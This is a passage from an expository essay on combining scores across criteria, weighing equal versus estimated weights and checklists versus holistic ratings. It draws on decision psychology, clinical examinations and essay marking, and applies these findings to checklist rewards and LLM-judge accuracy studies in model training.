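Negative correlations between attributes are common when the task is to choose among good options. McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, argues that nobody needs a formula to choose between an applicant with high test scores and high grades and one with low scores and low grades. The hard choices are among options that no other option beats on every attribute, where a gain on one attribute means a loss on another. For typical pairs of attributes, McClelland estimates correlations between −0.7 and −1 among such options.

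In one of McClelland's examples, two attributes have a correlation of −0.93 and true weights of 0.75 and 0.25. An equally weighted score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the true values. Choosing the option with the highest score loses less, because that option is a compromise with 90% of the best option's value. Reversing the two weights loses 40%. McClelland also reports a comparison of 24 cars on 11 attributes. By the Automobile Club of Southern California's own weights, the best car was worth 68 points, and the car that ranked first under equal weights was worth 59. The best car ranked first when the weights were based only on the rank order of the attributes.

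His reanalysis of the Denver bullets makes that case look less favorable to equal weights. On stopping power and severity of injury, only three of the 80 bullets could have ranked first, whatever the weights, and equal weights selected the middle one of those three. If the correct weight for stopping power had been 0.7, the selected bullet would have scored 0.45, against 0.70 for the best.

*In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) reaches the opposite conclusion for selection from the top of a ranking, arguing that different weights barely change the order. This follows from Wilks's theorem when the cues are positively correlated across the candidates being ranked, but McClelland argues that the correlation often stops being positive once the obviously weak candidates are removed.

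A GRPO group falls in between. It usually includes some responses that are worse than others on every criterion, and training uses the order of the whole group, so McClelland's extreme figures probably overstate the effect of the weights. But the responses are attempts by the same policy at the same prompt. If they are about equally good overall, they will differ mostly in their tradeoffs, such as giving up brevity for a fuller explanation, and the weights will determine which kind of response training favors.

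### The cost of estimating weights

Better weights exist in principle, but a regression has to estimate them from outcome data. In doing so it also fits chance patterns, and a few extreme cases can change its weights a lot. Equal weights avoid both problems because they use no outcome data. Minimally Sufficient (2018), in *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Prediction"*, treats this as an ordinary trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are usually somewhat wrong, but they do not change from one sample to the next, which is an advantage when data are few and noisy.

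A rough calculation shows how much data regression needs to outperform equal weights. Let $R^2$ be the share of the outcome's variance that the best weights would explain, and let $D$ be the drop in that share under equal weights. Fitting $k$ weights to $n$ cases adds about $(1-R^2)k/n$ to the squared error on new cases, while equal weights add $D$ whatever the sample size. Regression therefore starts to predict better at about $(1-R^2)/D$ cases per cue. If the best weights explain 30% of the variance and equal weights explain 26%, that is 0.70/0.04, or about 17.5 cases per cue.

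Dawes gives a similar rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue, based on simulations by several researchers. His own datasets fit this rule. Regression easily beat equal weights on the diagnosis data, which had 78 patients per cue, but lost to them on the Illinois grade data, which had nine students per cue.

The threshold can be much lower. *Differential Weighting for Prediction and Decision-Making Studies* (Newman, 1977) found in computer simulations that regression predicted new cases better than equal weights, except in samples of fewer than about 50 cases where the true weights were all positive and not far apart. Newman concluded that equal weighting is rarely appropriate. One of the correlation tables used in the simulations helps explain the disagreement. Its three cues have validities of 0.47, 0.81 and 0.74, and the best weights explain about 83% of the variance, against 71% for equal weights.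 With so little noise and such a large gain from the best weights, the calculation above puts the threshold below two cases per cue, though outcomes in psychology are seldom this predictable.

Newman recommends ridge regression, which makes the fitted weights less erratic by pulling them toward zero. It did better than ordinary regression in all his comparisons. A reader commenting on John D. Cook's *Robustness of equal weights* describes equal weighting as an extreme version of the same idea. Cook cautions that a crude sum may do as well as regression because important cues are missing or the outcome does not follow a weighted sum, in which case neither formula is good.

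By Dawes's rule, fitting weights for a checklist of seven criteria would take 105 to 140 cases, each a response to the same prompt with a trustworthy rating of its quality. Systems that write new criteria for every prompt have far fewer, so their weights are set by judgment, usually that of the model that wrote the checklist. Weights shared across prompts are easier to fit. The four category weights that Gunjal and colleagues used apply to thousands of checklists, so a developer with ratings for even a small fraction of the responses could estimate them well.

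### Conditions that a checklist can break

Wainer recommends orienting every cue so that higher values predict better outcomes, discarding any cue whose direction is unclear, putting the rest on a common scale, and adding them up. He notes that makers of mental tests had followed nearly the same procedure since the US Army's tests of the First World War. Test makers try out their items on many people and drop the poor ones. A checklist of yes/no criteria looks like such a test, but criteria that a model writes for a single prompt usually aren't tried out this way.

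Dawes calls the requirement about direction *conditional monotonicity*. A higher value on a cue must predict a better outcome whatever the values of the other cues, though the size of the benefit may vary. In the laboratory task with ellipses, the true value was $ij + jk + ik$, where the letters stand for size, eccentricity and grayness, so each feature was worth more when the others were high. Equal weights still reached a validity of 0.97 because more of any feature was always better. Dawes (1972) notes in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* that researchers often recode cues to make the direction consistent, and that the linear models ignore interactions that reverse it.

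Writing criteria for one prompt at a time makes this condition easier to meet. "Advises seeing a doctor" may be good for chest pain and pointless for a mild cold, but someone writing a checklist for a single prompt knows which case applies. Even then, the same feature can help one response and hurt another. A detailed, confident derivation improves an answer that gives the right dose, but it may make readers more likely to believe a wrong one.

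The other conditions are that no cue is far more important than the rest, that no cue is counted twice, and that the important cues are included. The table uses the validity formula to show how much breaking these conditions can reduce validity, with five invented, uncorrelated cues. One cue, like the dose in the bicarbonate question, has a validity of 0.6, and the other four have 0.1 each.

| Score | Validity |
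|---|---|
| Best possible weights | 0.63 |
| Strong cue alone | 0.60 |
| All five cues, equal weights | 0.45 |
| Same, with one weak cue pointing the wrong way | 0.36 |
| Same, with one weak cue counted three times | 0.33 |
| Four weak cues, strong cue missing | 0.20 |

Here, adding the four weak cues to the strong one with equal weight lowers the validity from 0.60 to 0.45. With two uncorrelated cues, adding the weaker one at equal weight lowers validity if it is less than about 41% as valid as the stronger. If the cues correlate at 0.5, the threshold is 73%. Hogarth and Karelaia analyze when a single cue predicts better than several, which depends mainly on how unequal the validities are and how strongly the cues correlate. A long checklist with one decisive criterion is prone to this problem, and adding more minor criteria, even sensible ones, makes it worse.

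Double counting is easy to miss when criteria word the same thing differently. On the bicarbonate checklist, one correct calculation can satisfy three criteria: applying the formula, showing the steps to 780 mEq, and using the patient's weight and blood values accurately. Once the pitfall is reversed, those three criteria account for 11 of the 23 points with the given weights, and three of seven with equal weights. Only one criterion covers the dose itself, so a checklist with equal weights can still give the arithmetic three times the influence of the recommendation.

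Missing criteria have the largest effect in the table, and changing the weights cannot correct for them. If a response to the bicarbonate question also recommended a dangerous drug, it would lose no points, because no item on the checklist covers other drugs.

### Spread as a hidden weight

The formulas above assume that all cues have the same standard deviation. Dawes calls it nonsensical to add test scores to grade averages without first rescaling them. Yes/no criteria can also have different standard deviations, even though each is worth 0 or 1. If a share $p$ of the responses meets a criterion, the criterion's standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 when half the responses meet it, 0.3 when 90% do, and 0 when all do, so a criterion that the whole group meets has no effect on training.

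A criterion's influence on the ranking depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores across responses. Suppose that 15 of 16 responses to the bicarbonate question give the right dose, and eight read the base deficit as a reason for caution. The standard deviations are 0.24 for the dose and 0.5 for caution, so with equal weights, the caution criterion contributes about twice as much spread to the scores as the dose criterion. With the given weights of 5 and 2, the products are 1.21 for the dose and 1.0 for caution, so the dose criterion contributes only about 1.2 times as much spread even though its weight is 2.5 times as large.

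This is not always a fault. When every response has the right dose, the grader should separate them on something else, and a response that gets the dose wrong still loses the full five points. Rescaling every criterion to the same spread, as the psychologists did with their cues, would also make some of the judge's mistakes more harmful. The gap between meeting and failing the dose criterion would grow to 4.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the criterion that splits the group evenly, so a single mistaken verdict on a criterion that nearly every response meets would do twice as much damage.

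The hidden weights also vary from prompt to prompt and shift as the policy learns to meet some criteria before others, so setting the weights once does not fix how much each criterion counts.

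## When the whole carries more than the sum of its parts

The formulas for weights assume that meeting a criterion adds the same amount to a response's quality whatever else the response contains. This assumption can fail for medical advice. Suppose a checklist has two items, "names the correct illness" and "gives a full treatment plan for the illness it names". A response that meets neither is worth 0 to the patient, a correct diagnosis alone is worth 1, and a correct diagnosis with a plan is worth 2. A plan without the correct diagnosis is worth −1, because it treats the wrong illness.

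| Response | Value to the patient | Plain count | Best additive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correct diagnosis only | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Treatment plan only | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last column shows the weighted sum that comes closest to the true values, by squared error, when the four kinds of response are equally common. It starts at −0.5, adds 2 for a correct diagnosis and adds nothing for a plan, even though a plan always changes the true value. A plan raises the value by 1 when the diagnosis is right and lowers it by 1 when the diagnosis is wrong, so the two effects average to zero.

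The plain count gives the harmful response the same score as the useful one, and a higher score than a response that does nothing. A policy that cannot diagnose the illness could raise its score from 0 to 1 by adding a treatment plan, even though this would lower the true value of its advice from 0 to −1. Across the four responses, the count has a correlation of 0.63 with the true value, compared with 0.89 for the diagnosis item alone.

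If $d$ and $t$ are 1 when the response meets the diagnosis and treatment criteria and 0 otherwise, the exact value is $d - t + 2dt$. The last term is an *interaction*, in which the effect of one criterion depends on the other. Psychologists call this kind of information *configural*. In this example, the interaction also breaks the condition that Dawes called conditional monotonicity, because meeting the treatment criterion raises the value when the diagnosis criterion is met and lowers it otherwise.

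Cues carry configural information when they predict more together than they do separately. *The utilization of configural indicators in decision making* gives a mild example, in which one cue points to the right one of two outcomes 70% of the time and a second cue is no better than chance by itself. When the second cue has one value, the first is right 90% of the time, and when it has the other value, the first is also no better than chance. Paul Meehl described the extreme case in *Configural Scoring* (1950). Patients and healthy people can answer "true" equally often on each of two true/false questions, yet the two answers together separate the groups perfectly if patients always answer both questions alike and healthy people never do.

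A checklist can capture such a pattern if its writer foresees it. "Recommends the right treatment for the right illness" is a single yes/no item that covers the product $dt$. A sum is therefore at a disadvantage only when good judgment depends on combinations that no item covers.

### The search for patterns in expert judgment

Experts generally believe they use such combinations. Meehl thought that the profiles of psychotic and neurotic patients on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a standard personality test, differed in ways that were "highly configural in character", so adding up single scales should work badly. He collected the 29 psychologists' judgments described earlier partly to test this.

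Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reports that later research did not confirm Meehl's conjecture. A formula that adds three of the test's scales and subtracts two others reached a validity of 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.39 for the best of the 29. The formula weights all five scales equally, but it came from earlier research on the test, and someone without diagnoses to learn from might have picked other scales.

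The psychologists had some insight that a weighted sum missed. In the lens model, the term with $C$ measures how much that insight contributed to validity. With Goldberg's averages, inconsistency lowered the typical psychologist's validity by about 0.07, and nonlinear insight raised it by about 0.05. A formula fitted to the psychologist's own judgments leaves out both effects, so its validity was slightly higher.

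Goldberg also averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists. Averaging removed much of the inconsistency, which now lowered validity by only about 0.04, while the nonlinear part still added about 0.05. The averaged judgment had a validity of 0.35, against 0.33 for the formula fitted to it. The margin is tiny, and both were well below the five-scale sum, but the reversal suggests that the psychologists really were using patterns and that their inconsistency had hidden this. Ganzach (1998) cites this nonlinear accuracy as evidence for testing nonlinear rules by what they add to linear ones, rather than by whether they beat a linear rule on their own.

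Other studies measured how much experts use configural information, not whether using it makes them more accurate. Hoffman, Slovic and Rorer (1968) had radiologists judge from signs on an X-ray whether a stomach ulcer was malignant, then used analysis of variance to separate the effect of each sign from the effects of combinations. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) reports that the radiologists interpreted many signs in light of others, but that a weighted sum of the signs still predicted most of the variation in their diagnoses.

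Slovic then applied the method to two stockbrokers. They rated 128 invented companies on the chance that the share price would rise substantially within 6 to 12 months. Eleven facts described each company, each reduced to one of two values, such as a high or low dividend yield. These facts could be combined in 2,048 ways, so Slovic used a balanced sixteenth of the combinations, enough to estimate the effects of single facts and pairs of facts.

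For the first broker, six facts taken individually accounted for about 72% of the variance in the ratings, and interactions accounted for another 7%. For the second, the figures were 80% and 5%. As with the treatment plan, the effect of one fact could reverse. The first broker counted a high dividend yield in a company's favor when its profit margin was falling and against it when the margin was rising. He explained that a growing company usually keeps its cash to invest, so a large dividend suggests weak prospects, while in a declining company the dividend makes up for poor earnings.

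### Why a small share of variance can mislead

Slovic doubted that 7% and 5% were the right numbers. Variance depends on squared effects, so an interaction that moves the rating a third as far as a single fact accounts for only a ninth as much variance. When he measured how far each effect moved the average rating, interactions made up 27% of the total for the first broker and 19% for the second. He also considered counting every fact that took part in a significant interaction as configural, which gave 36% and 85%. The second broker's figure therefore ranges from 5% to 85%, depending on the definition.

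The brokers' ratings correlated only 0.32, but they had two interactions in common, with almost identical forms, so these are unlikely to be just noise. The companies were invented, so there are no share prices to show whether the interactions improved the forecasts.

The share of variance an interaction accounts for also depends on how often the combinations that reveal it occur. In the medical example, the interaction accounts for 20% of the variance in value when all four kinds of response are equally common. Now suppose that 49% of responses have both the diagnosis and the plan, 49% have neither, 1% have only the diagnosis, and 1% have only the plan. The best additive formula still gives the plan zero weight, but the interaction now accounts for less than 2% of the variance. A researcher would reasonably call it negligible, even though the 1% of responses with a treatment for the wrong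 illness are as harmful as before.

Training also depends on more than the average over today's responses. If the reward favors a rare kind of response, the policy will produce it more often, and the interaction will then matter more.

### The broken leg

Meehl's best-known example of when to overrule a formula comes from his 1954 book. A formula based on facts such as age and academic field gives a 0.9 probability that a professor will go to the movies that evening. Then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible would abandon the formula, because the broken leg is almost certain to decide the outcome and is too rare to appear in a table of past cases.

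The broken leg is both a missing cue and an interaction, because it makes all the other cues irrelevant. The dangerous drug that the bicarbonate checklist did not cover is similar, since a judge reading the whole response could notice it and reject the answer.

Letting an expert override a formula helps only if the expert does it sparingly. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no predictions right. If an expert reverses 20 predictions, 15 of which the formula had wrong, the number of errors falls from 100 to 90. If the expert reverses 200, 60 of which the formula had wrong, that corrects 60 errors but adds 140, and the number of errors rises to 180. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in their 1989 review that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions.

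In *Wanted—A Good Cookbook* (1956), Meehl wrote that a therapist has powers that are practically impossible to duplicate, because the therapist is an organism like the client, but that straightforward prediction was a poor way to show them. Recognizing a good performance might be a better way to show those powers.

### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

Medical schools have compared checklists with overall ratings for decades, mostly in the *objective structured clinical examination* (OSCE). Candidates move through short stations, where they examine an actor playing a patient or carry out a procedure on a physical model. An examiner either ticks off specific actions on a checklist written for that station or rates broader qualities of the performance on a *global rating scale*.

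Regehr and colleagues (1998) tested 53 surgery residents, in their first to sixth year of training, at eight 15-minute stations with models of operations. Two surgeons marked each station. One completed a checklist and then a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

Reliability across stations is high when residents who do well at one station also do well at others. It was 0.79 for the checklist, 0.85 for the global rating alone and 0.89 for the global rating made after a checklist. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the checklist would need about 17 stations instead of eight to reach 0.89. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the global rating from the same examiner raised this to 71%.

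The examiners were already experts, and filling in the checklist first did not make their global ratings significantly better than global ratings alone. This is close to comparing a checklist-guided overall score with a holistic one. Level of training is an imperfect standard for judging the ratings, because an examiner may rate a resident highly just for seeming senior. But the researchers found a very similar pattern when they used independent evaluations of the finished operations instead.

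Brian Hodges and colleagues (1999) compared 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 practicing family physicians on two simulated psychiatric interviews. The practicing physicians got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A common explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer questions because they know which ones matter, while a checklist gives points for each question asked. The bare but correct reply to the bicarbonate question lost points in the same way, scoring 0.19.

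The finding became something of a doctrine in medical education, although it came from only two stations. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested it on 27 stations from three examinations of internal-medicine residents in their first four years. Only one station showed a rise with training in global ratings but not in checklist scores. At 13 stations, the two rose equally. Wood and Pugh concluded that checklists can detect growing expertise and that the choice between the methods should depend on the purpose of the examination.

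The results of a systematic review of 45 studies, with searches up to February 2013, were also more favorable to checklists than those of the early studies. All 45 studies used both methods in simulations, and about half were in surgery. The pooled reliabilities were as follows.

| Agreement | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
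| Across items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Checklists and global ratings correlated at 0.76, almost as high as the correlation between two raters using the same form, so in a typical study they ranked candidates similarly. They also usually correlated similarly with other measures, such as level of training. Global ratings were more consistent across stations, and examiners could use one global rating form for many tasks. High agreement across items may partly be a *halo effect*, in which a good general impression raises the score on every item.

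Individual studies vary a great deal around these averages. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which covered 144 residents, the checklist had poor reliability and a correlation of 0.19 with the global rating. The global rating correlated weakly with a separate knowledge test, at 0.27, and the checklist had no significant relation to that test. By contrast, *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* found that both methods separated 45 physicians by expertise in heart ultrasound, and that the checklist was more reliable. Checklist items are usually scored yes or no, which gives a barely adequate action the same credit as an excellent one. This checklist used a five-point scale, and the researchers suggest that is why it did well.

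Checklist items usually come from a panel of experts who agree on the essential actions. But according to *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, the combined items often fail to show whether a candidate who performed poorly lacked knowledge, skill or sound reasoning.

### Marking essays

Overall marks for essays can be very unreliable. In a study by Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton (1961), 53 readers from several professions sorted 300 student essays into nine grades without instructions on what to look for. Almost all the essays (94%) received at least seven different grades, and the typical correlation between two readers was 0.31. The readers fell into groups that cared about different things, including ideas, organization and mechanics, so much of the disagreement was about what makes an essay good. A shared set of criteria can reduce that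 kind of disagreement.

Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby (2007) reviewed 75 studies of rubrics and concluded that they can make marking more reliable, especially if they score parts separately, fit the specific topic and come with examples or training, but that a rubric does not in itself make the marks valid. Markers can all give an essay the same mark using criteria that miss what is good about it.

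Royce Sadler's case against preset criteria in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009) centers on a mismatch that university teachers often report. A piece of work strikes them as brilliant but scores only as good on the separate criteria, or a piece they find mediocre scores well on every criterion. Teachers who trust the rubric have to accept a grade they think is wrong, and some teachers adjust the separate scores until the total matches their impression.

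Sadler blames the method for this mismatch. Far too many qualities could matter in an essay to list them all, so any rubric leaves some out, and a marker may discover only while reading that an omitted quality is decisive for this piece. The listed qualities also overlap. Coherence depends on structure, and clarity depends on both, so a marker cannot score each one independently. Finally, there is no theory of how to add up the scores. Sadler would have markers judge the whole essay first and then use whichever criteria explain the judgment.

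He explains how a sum can go wrong, but we can't tell from the mismatch alone which grade is right. The teacher might find a piece brilliant because it has a quality missing from the rubric, because its style is fluent, or because the essay before it was weak. We can tell these apart only by comparing both grades with something else, such as the average judgment of many other readers.

*Comparative judgment* tries to keep the overall impression while averaging out its noise. Judges see two pieces of work at a time and say which is better, with no marking scheme. A statistical model then places all the pieces on one scale. In the usual version, the probability that piece A beats piece B is

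$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the estimated qualities of the two pieces. The psychologist Louis Thurstone introduced the idea in 1927, and most reward models learn from pairs of responses with the same equation. A judge who is harsh with everyone does no damage, because only the choice within each pair counts.

San Verhavert and colleagues (2019) analyzed 49 such assessments and found that each piece needed about 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Ranking 16 essays with a reliability of 0.70 would therefore take about 80 to 112 comparisons, out of 120 possible pairs.

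Tom Bramley (2015) showed that some high reliability figures in this research were artifacts. Many systems choose later pairs based on the results of earlier ones, which can produce high reliability even when simulated judges pick winners at random. Kate Tremain Kelly, Mary Richardson and Talia Isaacs (2022) challenge the claim that the method is valid simply because its judges are experts. Judges can agree because they all reward length or neat handwriting, which is hard to detect without written reasons.

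### Why this fits with the prediction studies

In most of the prediction studies, the expert and the formula used the same coded facts to predict a future outcome, such as a student's grades. An examiner, by contrast, watches the performance itself. A surgeon giving a global rating can see hesitation, clumsy movements or a risky step that no checklist item mentions. These are part of the quality being judged, but the checklist score leaves them out. If the global rating outperforms the checklist under these conditions, the reason may be that the examiner had more relevant information, so the result is weak evidence about whether people are good at combining information.

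Seeing the whole performance does not always help an expert. The assessors in Yu and Kuncel's study also watched the candidates, yet their overall ratings predicted later performance no better than randomly weighted sums of their own ratings on seven broad dimensions. Those seven ratings apparently captured most of the relevant things the assessors had noticed, so an overall judgment added little.

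Many global rating scales look more like those seven dimensions than like a single impression. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* (1997), an earlier test with 20 residents, used detailed global rating forms alongside operation-specific checklists and a separate pass/fail judgment. Examiners typically use such forms to rate several qualities, such as care with tissue and economy of movement, and then add up the ratings. In the emergency-care study, a nine-item competency scale correlated 0.85 with the global performance scale, although a halo effect may explain some of this correlation. The examination studies therefore often compare a sum of a few broad, graded judgments with a sum of many narrow yes/no ones.

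Broad criteria leave more to the examiner's judgment, and even narrow ones can depend on the overall impression. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave expert and novice radiologists chest films with a clinical history that suggested either a normal patient or bronchiolitis, an inflammation of the small airways. For the difficult films, the researchers made up the histories and varied which history accompanied each film. The history changed both the diagnoses and the features the radiologists reported seeing. Adding up those features would have removed the inconsistency in how the radiologists combined them, but not any errors that a misleading history had already caused in the features themselves.

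## How accurately model judges grade by parts and as a whole

Researchers can compare the two ways of grading more cleanly in language models than in human examiners, because they can give one model the same response under different instructions and check each grade against a label. Such studies train no policy, so they measure a judge's accuracy on responses that nobody has optimized against its score. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the studies differ in what the judge had to list and what counted as the right grade.

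### Listing what an answer says or what it should say

A popular way to make a judge more careful is to have it split a response into claims and check each one. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether this helps. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported by the reference. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

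Zhang compared four prompts. With the candidate-side prompt, the judge lists the claims in the candidate and looks for each one in the reference. With the reference-side prompt, it lists the claims in the reference and looks for each one in the candidate. With the bidirectional prompt, it does both. With the holistic prompt, it grades the candidate as a whole without listing claims.

The test used 200 questions from each of three public datasets, with two candidate answers per question, for 400 rows per dataset. One candidate was always an exact copy of the reference. Every design accepted this copy at least 94% of the time, so differences in accuracy came mainly from the other candidate. For ASQA, whose references cover several readings of an ambiguous question, the other candidate gave the first half of the answers. For QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, it gave the first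 half of the list. For TruthfulQA, it was a wrong answer, typically a common misconception. The table gives the accuracy on ASQA in percent.

| Design | Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 77.75 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 71.5 |
| Holistic | 85.0 | 72.0 | 69.75 | 81.0 |
| Reference-side | 97.5 | 93.25 | 86.75 | not run |
| Bidirectional | 90.0 | 80.25 | 75.5 | not run |

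Holistic grading was 7.25 to 15.5 points more accurate than grading by listing the candidate's claims, and listing the reference's claims was another 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. A judge that called every ASQA answer supported would be right half the time. GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite did little better than that when prompted to list the candidate's claims, and they recognized only 16% and 12.5% of the incomplete answers.

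One ASQA question asks when construction started on the Sydney Harbour Bridge. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, but the candidate gives only the first date. Opus 4.6 labeled this answer partially supported under the holistic and reference-side prompts, but supported under the candidate-side prompt, which had it list the candidate's claims. The list missed the omission because it covered only what the answer said. Naming completeness in the candidate-side prompt did not solve the problem. On a sample of 50 rows, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with that prompt, compared with 88% to 94% for three wordings of the holistic prompt.

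On TruthfulQA the order reversed, because the fault there is in a statement the answer contains. Candidate-side grading was at least as accurate as holistic grading for all four judges. The difference was clear for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, where candidate-side grading did better on 12 questions and worse on none. In one example, the candidate answer was that you have to drive on the right side of the road, while the reference answer was that it depends on the country. Opus 4.6 labeled the candidate partially supported with the holistic prompt and unsupported, the correct label, with the candidate-side prompt.

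A model wrote the criteria in RaR-Medicine's checklists from reference answers, so the checklists resemble the reference-side list. Zhang's reference-side result is therefore evidence in their favor, and the result for candidate-side grading doesn't count against them. The checklists' main weakness, which the reference-side prompt shares, is that they don't cover anything the candidate adds. Checking both sides would cover these additions, but on ASQA it was less accurate than checking the reference alone and used 71% to 74% more tokens than holistic grading.

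Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about adding up scores on separate criteria. First, the holistic prompt asked the judge to consider correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and robustness to style bias, which makes it closer to a checklist-guided overall score than to a bare rating. Second, the judge chose the final label itself in all four designs, so the experiment compares options for what a judge should list but doesn't test whether a formula should combine the results.

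### Whether an omission is a fault

The reference-side judge did well on ASQA partly because Zhang had made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's answers, and that judge checks for almost exactly this kind of omission. To test the labels, Zhang graded 60 rows by hand. Nine grades differed from the constructed labels, all for ASQA answers that Zhang considered correct although they left something out. One gave the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment but omitted its passage through Congress, which the reference included.

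| Rows correct out of 60, across three judges | Constructed labels | Zhang's own labels |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate-side | 48–53 | 54–55 |
| Holistic | 50–55 | 52–53 |
| Reference-side | 55–59 | 50–52 |

The order reversed for every judge. This is weak evidence that candidate-side grading is better, because one person did the labeling and candidate-side and holistic grading differed by only one or two rows. The reversal does show that the ranking depends on whether omissions count as faults. Zhang also had two models write 100 new answers to ASQA questions, and the reference-side judges accepted only 19% to 36% of them as complete. Nobody had checked the answers against the references, so some of the rejections were probably right.

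Anyone who writes a checklist from a reference answer makes the same choice. If they turn every detail of the reference into a criterion, each omission counts as a fault, as with the bare but correct reply about bicarbonate.

### Agreement with human ratings

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) used Kendall's τ to measure how closely GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B agreed with human raters. Kendall's τ is 1 when two sets of scores rank every pair the same way and 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

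In one test, three experts judged how well 250 responses followed instructions. They gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 5 and answered a checklist of yes/no questions about it. The table shows how well each model agreed with the experts when it used the same format.

| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Overall rating, with three examples | 0.59 | 0.58 |
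| Yes/no questions, one per call | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Yes/no questions, all in one call | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Both models matched the experts better on overall ratings than on the separate questions. They did worst when they answered all the questions at once, because they were then heavily biased toward answering yes.

The essay results depended on the assignment. On one of the three assignments, GPT-4o's agreement with human raters was 0.44 for overall scores and 0.47 to 0.55 for separate traits such as organization, when it scored each trait in its own call and saw examples. On the other two, its overall scores agreed with the raters' about as well as its best trait scores did. Huynh and colleagues suggest that scoring traits separately helped on that one assignment because its overall rubric was unusually complicated.

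Comparing a set of trait scores with one overall score requires a way to combine the traits. The study ranked essay A above essay B only if A was at least as good on every trait and better on at least one, a rule called *Pareto dominance*. This avoids choosing weights, but it leaves a pair unranked if even one trait disagrees with the others. With five unrelated traits and no ties, one essay would dominate the other in only one pair out of 16, whereas a sum would rank nearly every pair.

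Huynh and colleagues argue that this strictness partly explains why trait-by-trait grading did poorly. They did not try another rule on the same essays, and some of their own results weaken the explanation. GPT-4o's trait scores agreed with its overall scores at 0.75 to 0.88 under the same rule. Agreement can therefore be high under dominance, at least when all the traits follow one general impression, as they would under a halo effect. The comparisons between a model's score and a human's score on the same trait also did not use the rule.

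For the instruction-following task, the checklist score was the share of yes answers instead of dominance. The experts' checklist scores agreed with their overall ratings at only about 0.54, so even a model that filled in the checklist exactly as they did would have matched those ratings only moderately. The experts may have cared more about some instructions than others, or noticed things that no question covered.

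### Harsh grades and wrong rankings

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, report a larger advantage for overall scores. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical scores and 0 for chance agreement, and which penalizes larger gaps more heavily. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of five models, reached 0.60 on 24,728 essays with overall scores. It averaged 0.32 on 6,482 essays by English learners, which human raters had scored on six traits. The two sets had different essays and writers, and the researchers did not add up the trait scores, so this is only indirect evidence about summed scores.

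Much of the gap also reflects harshness, which matters little for a reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the model's scores and the human scores, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_h$ their standard deviations, and $b$ the average difference between them. Then

$$\kappa = \frac{2\rho\,\sigma_m\sigma_h}{\sigma_m^2+\sigma_h^2+b^2}$$

Kucia and colleagues give every quantity except $\rho$, so we can solve for it. The results are approximate because the published figures are rounded and averaged over two subsets of essays.

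| Score | Kappa | Average difference | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 | 0.58 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 | 0.55 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 | 0.44 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 | 0.47 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 | 0.52 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 | 0.50 |

The model's kappa was three times as high for overall scores as for grammar, but its correlations were closer, at 0.61 and 0.50. It marked grammar about a full point too low on a five-point scale, which lowers kappa but not correlation, and it still ranked the essays reasonably well. A constant offset cancels out under GRPO, which subtracts the mean reward of each group.

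Kucia and colleagues also found that full descriptions of each score level raised kappa for overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered it for the six traits from 0.32 to 0.24. They conclude that short prompts work better for traits. But after the same correction, the average implied correlation for the traits is about 0.51 with short prompts and 0.50 with full ones, so the longer prompt mostly made the model harsher.

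### Verdicts that depend on the rest of the list

Summing checklist verdicts into a score assumes that each verdict depends only on the response and one criterion. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) shows that this assumption often fails when a judge grades the whole checklist in one call. The failure, called *rubric interference*, occurs when the verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the response stays the same.

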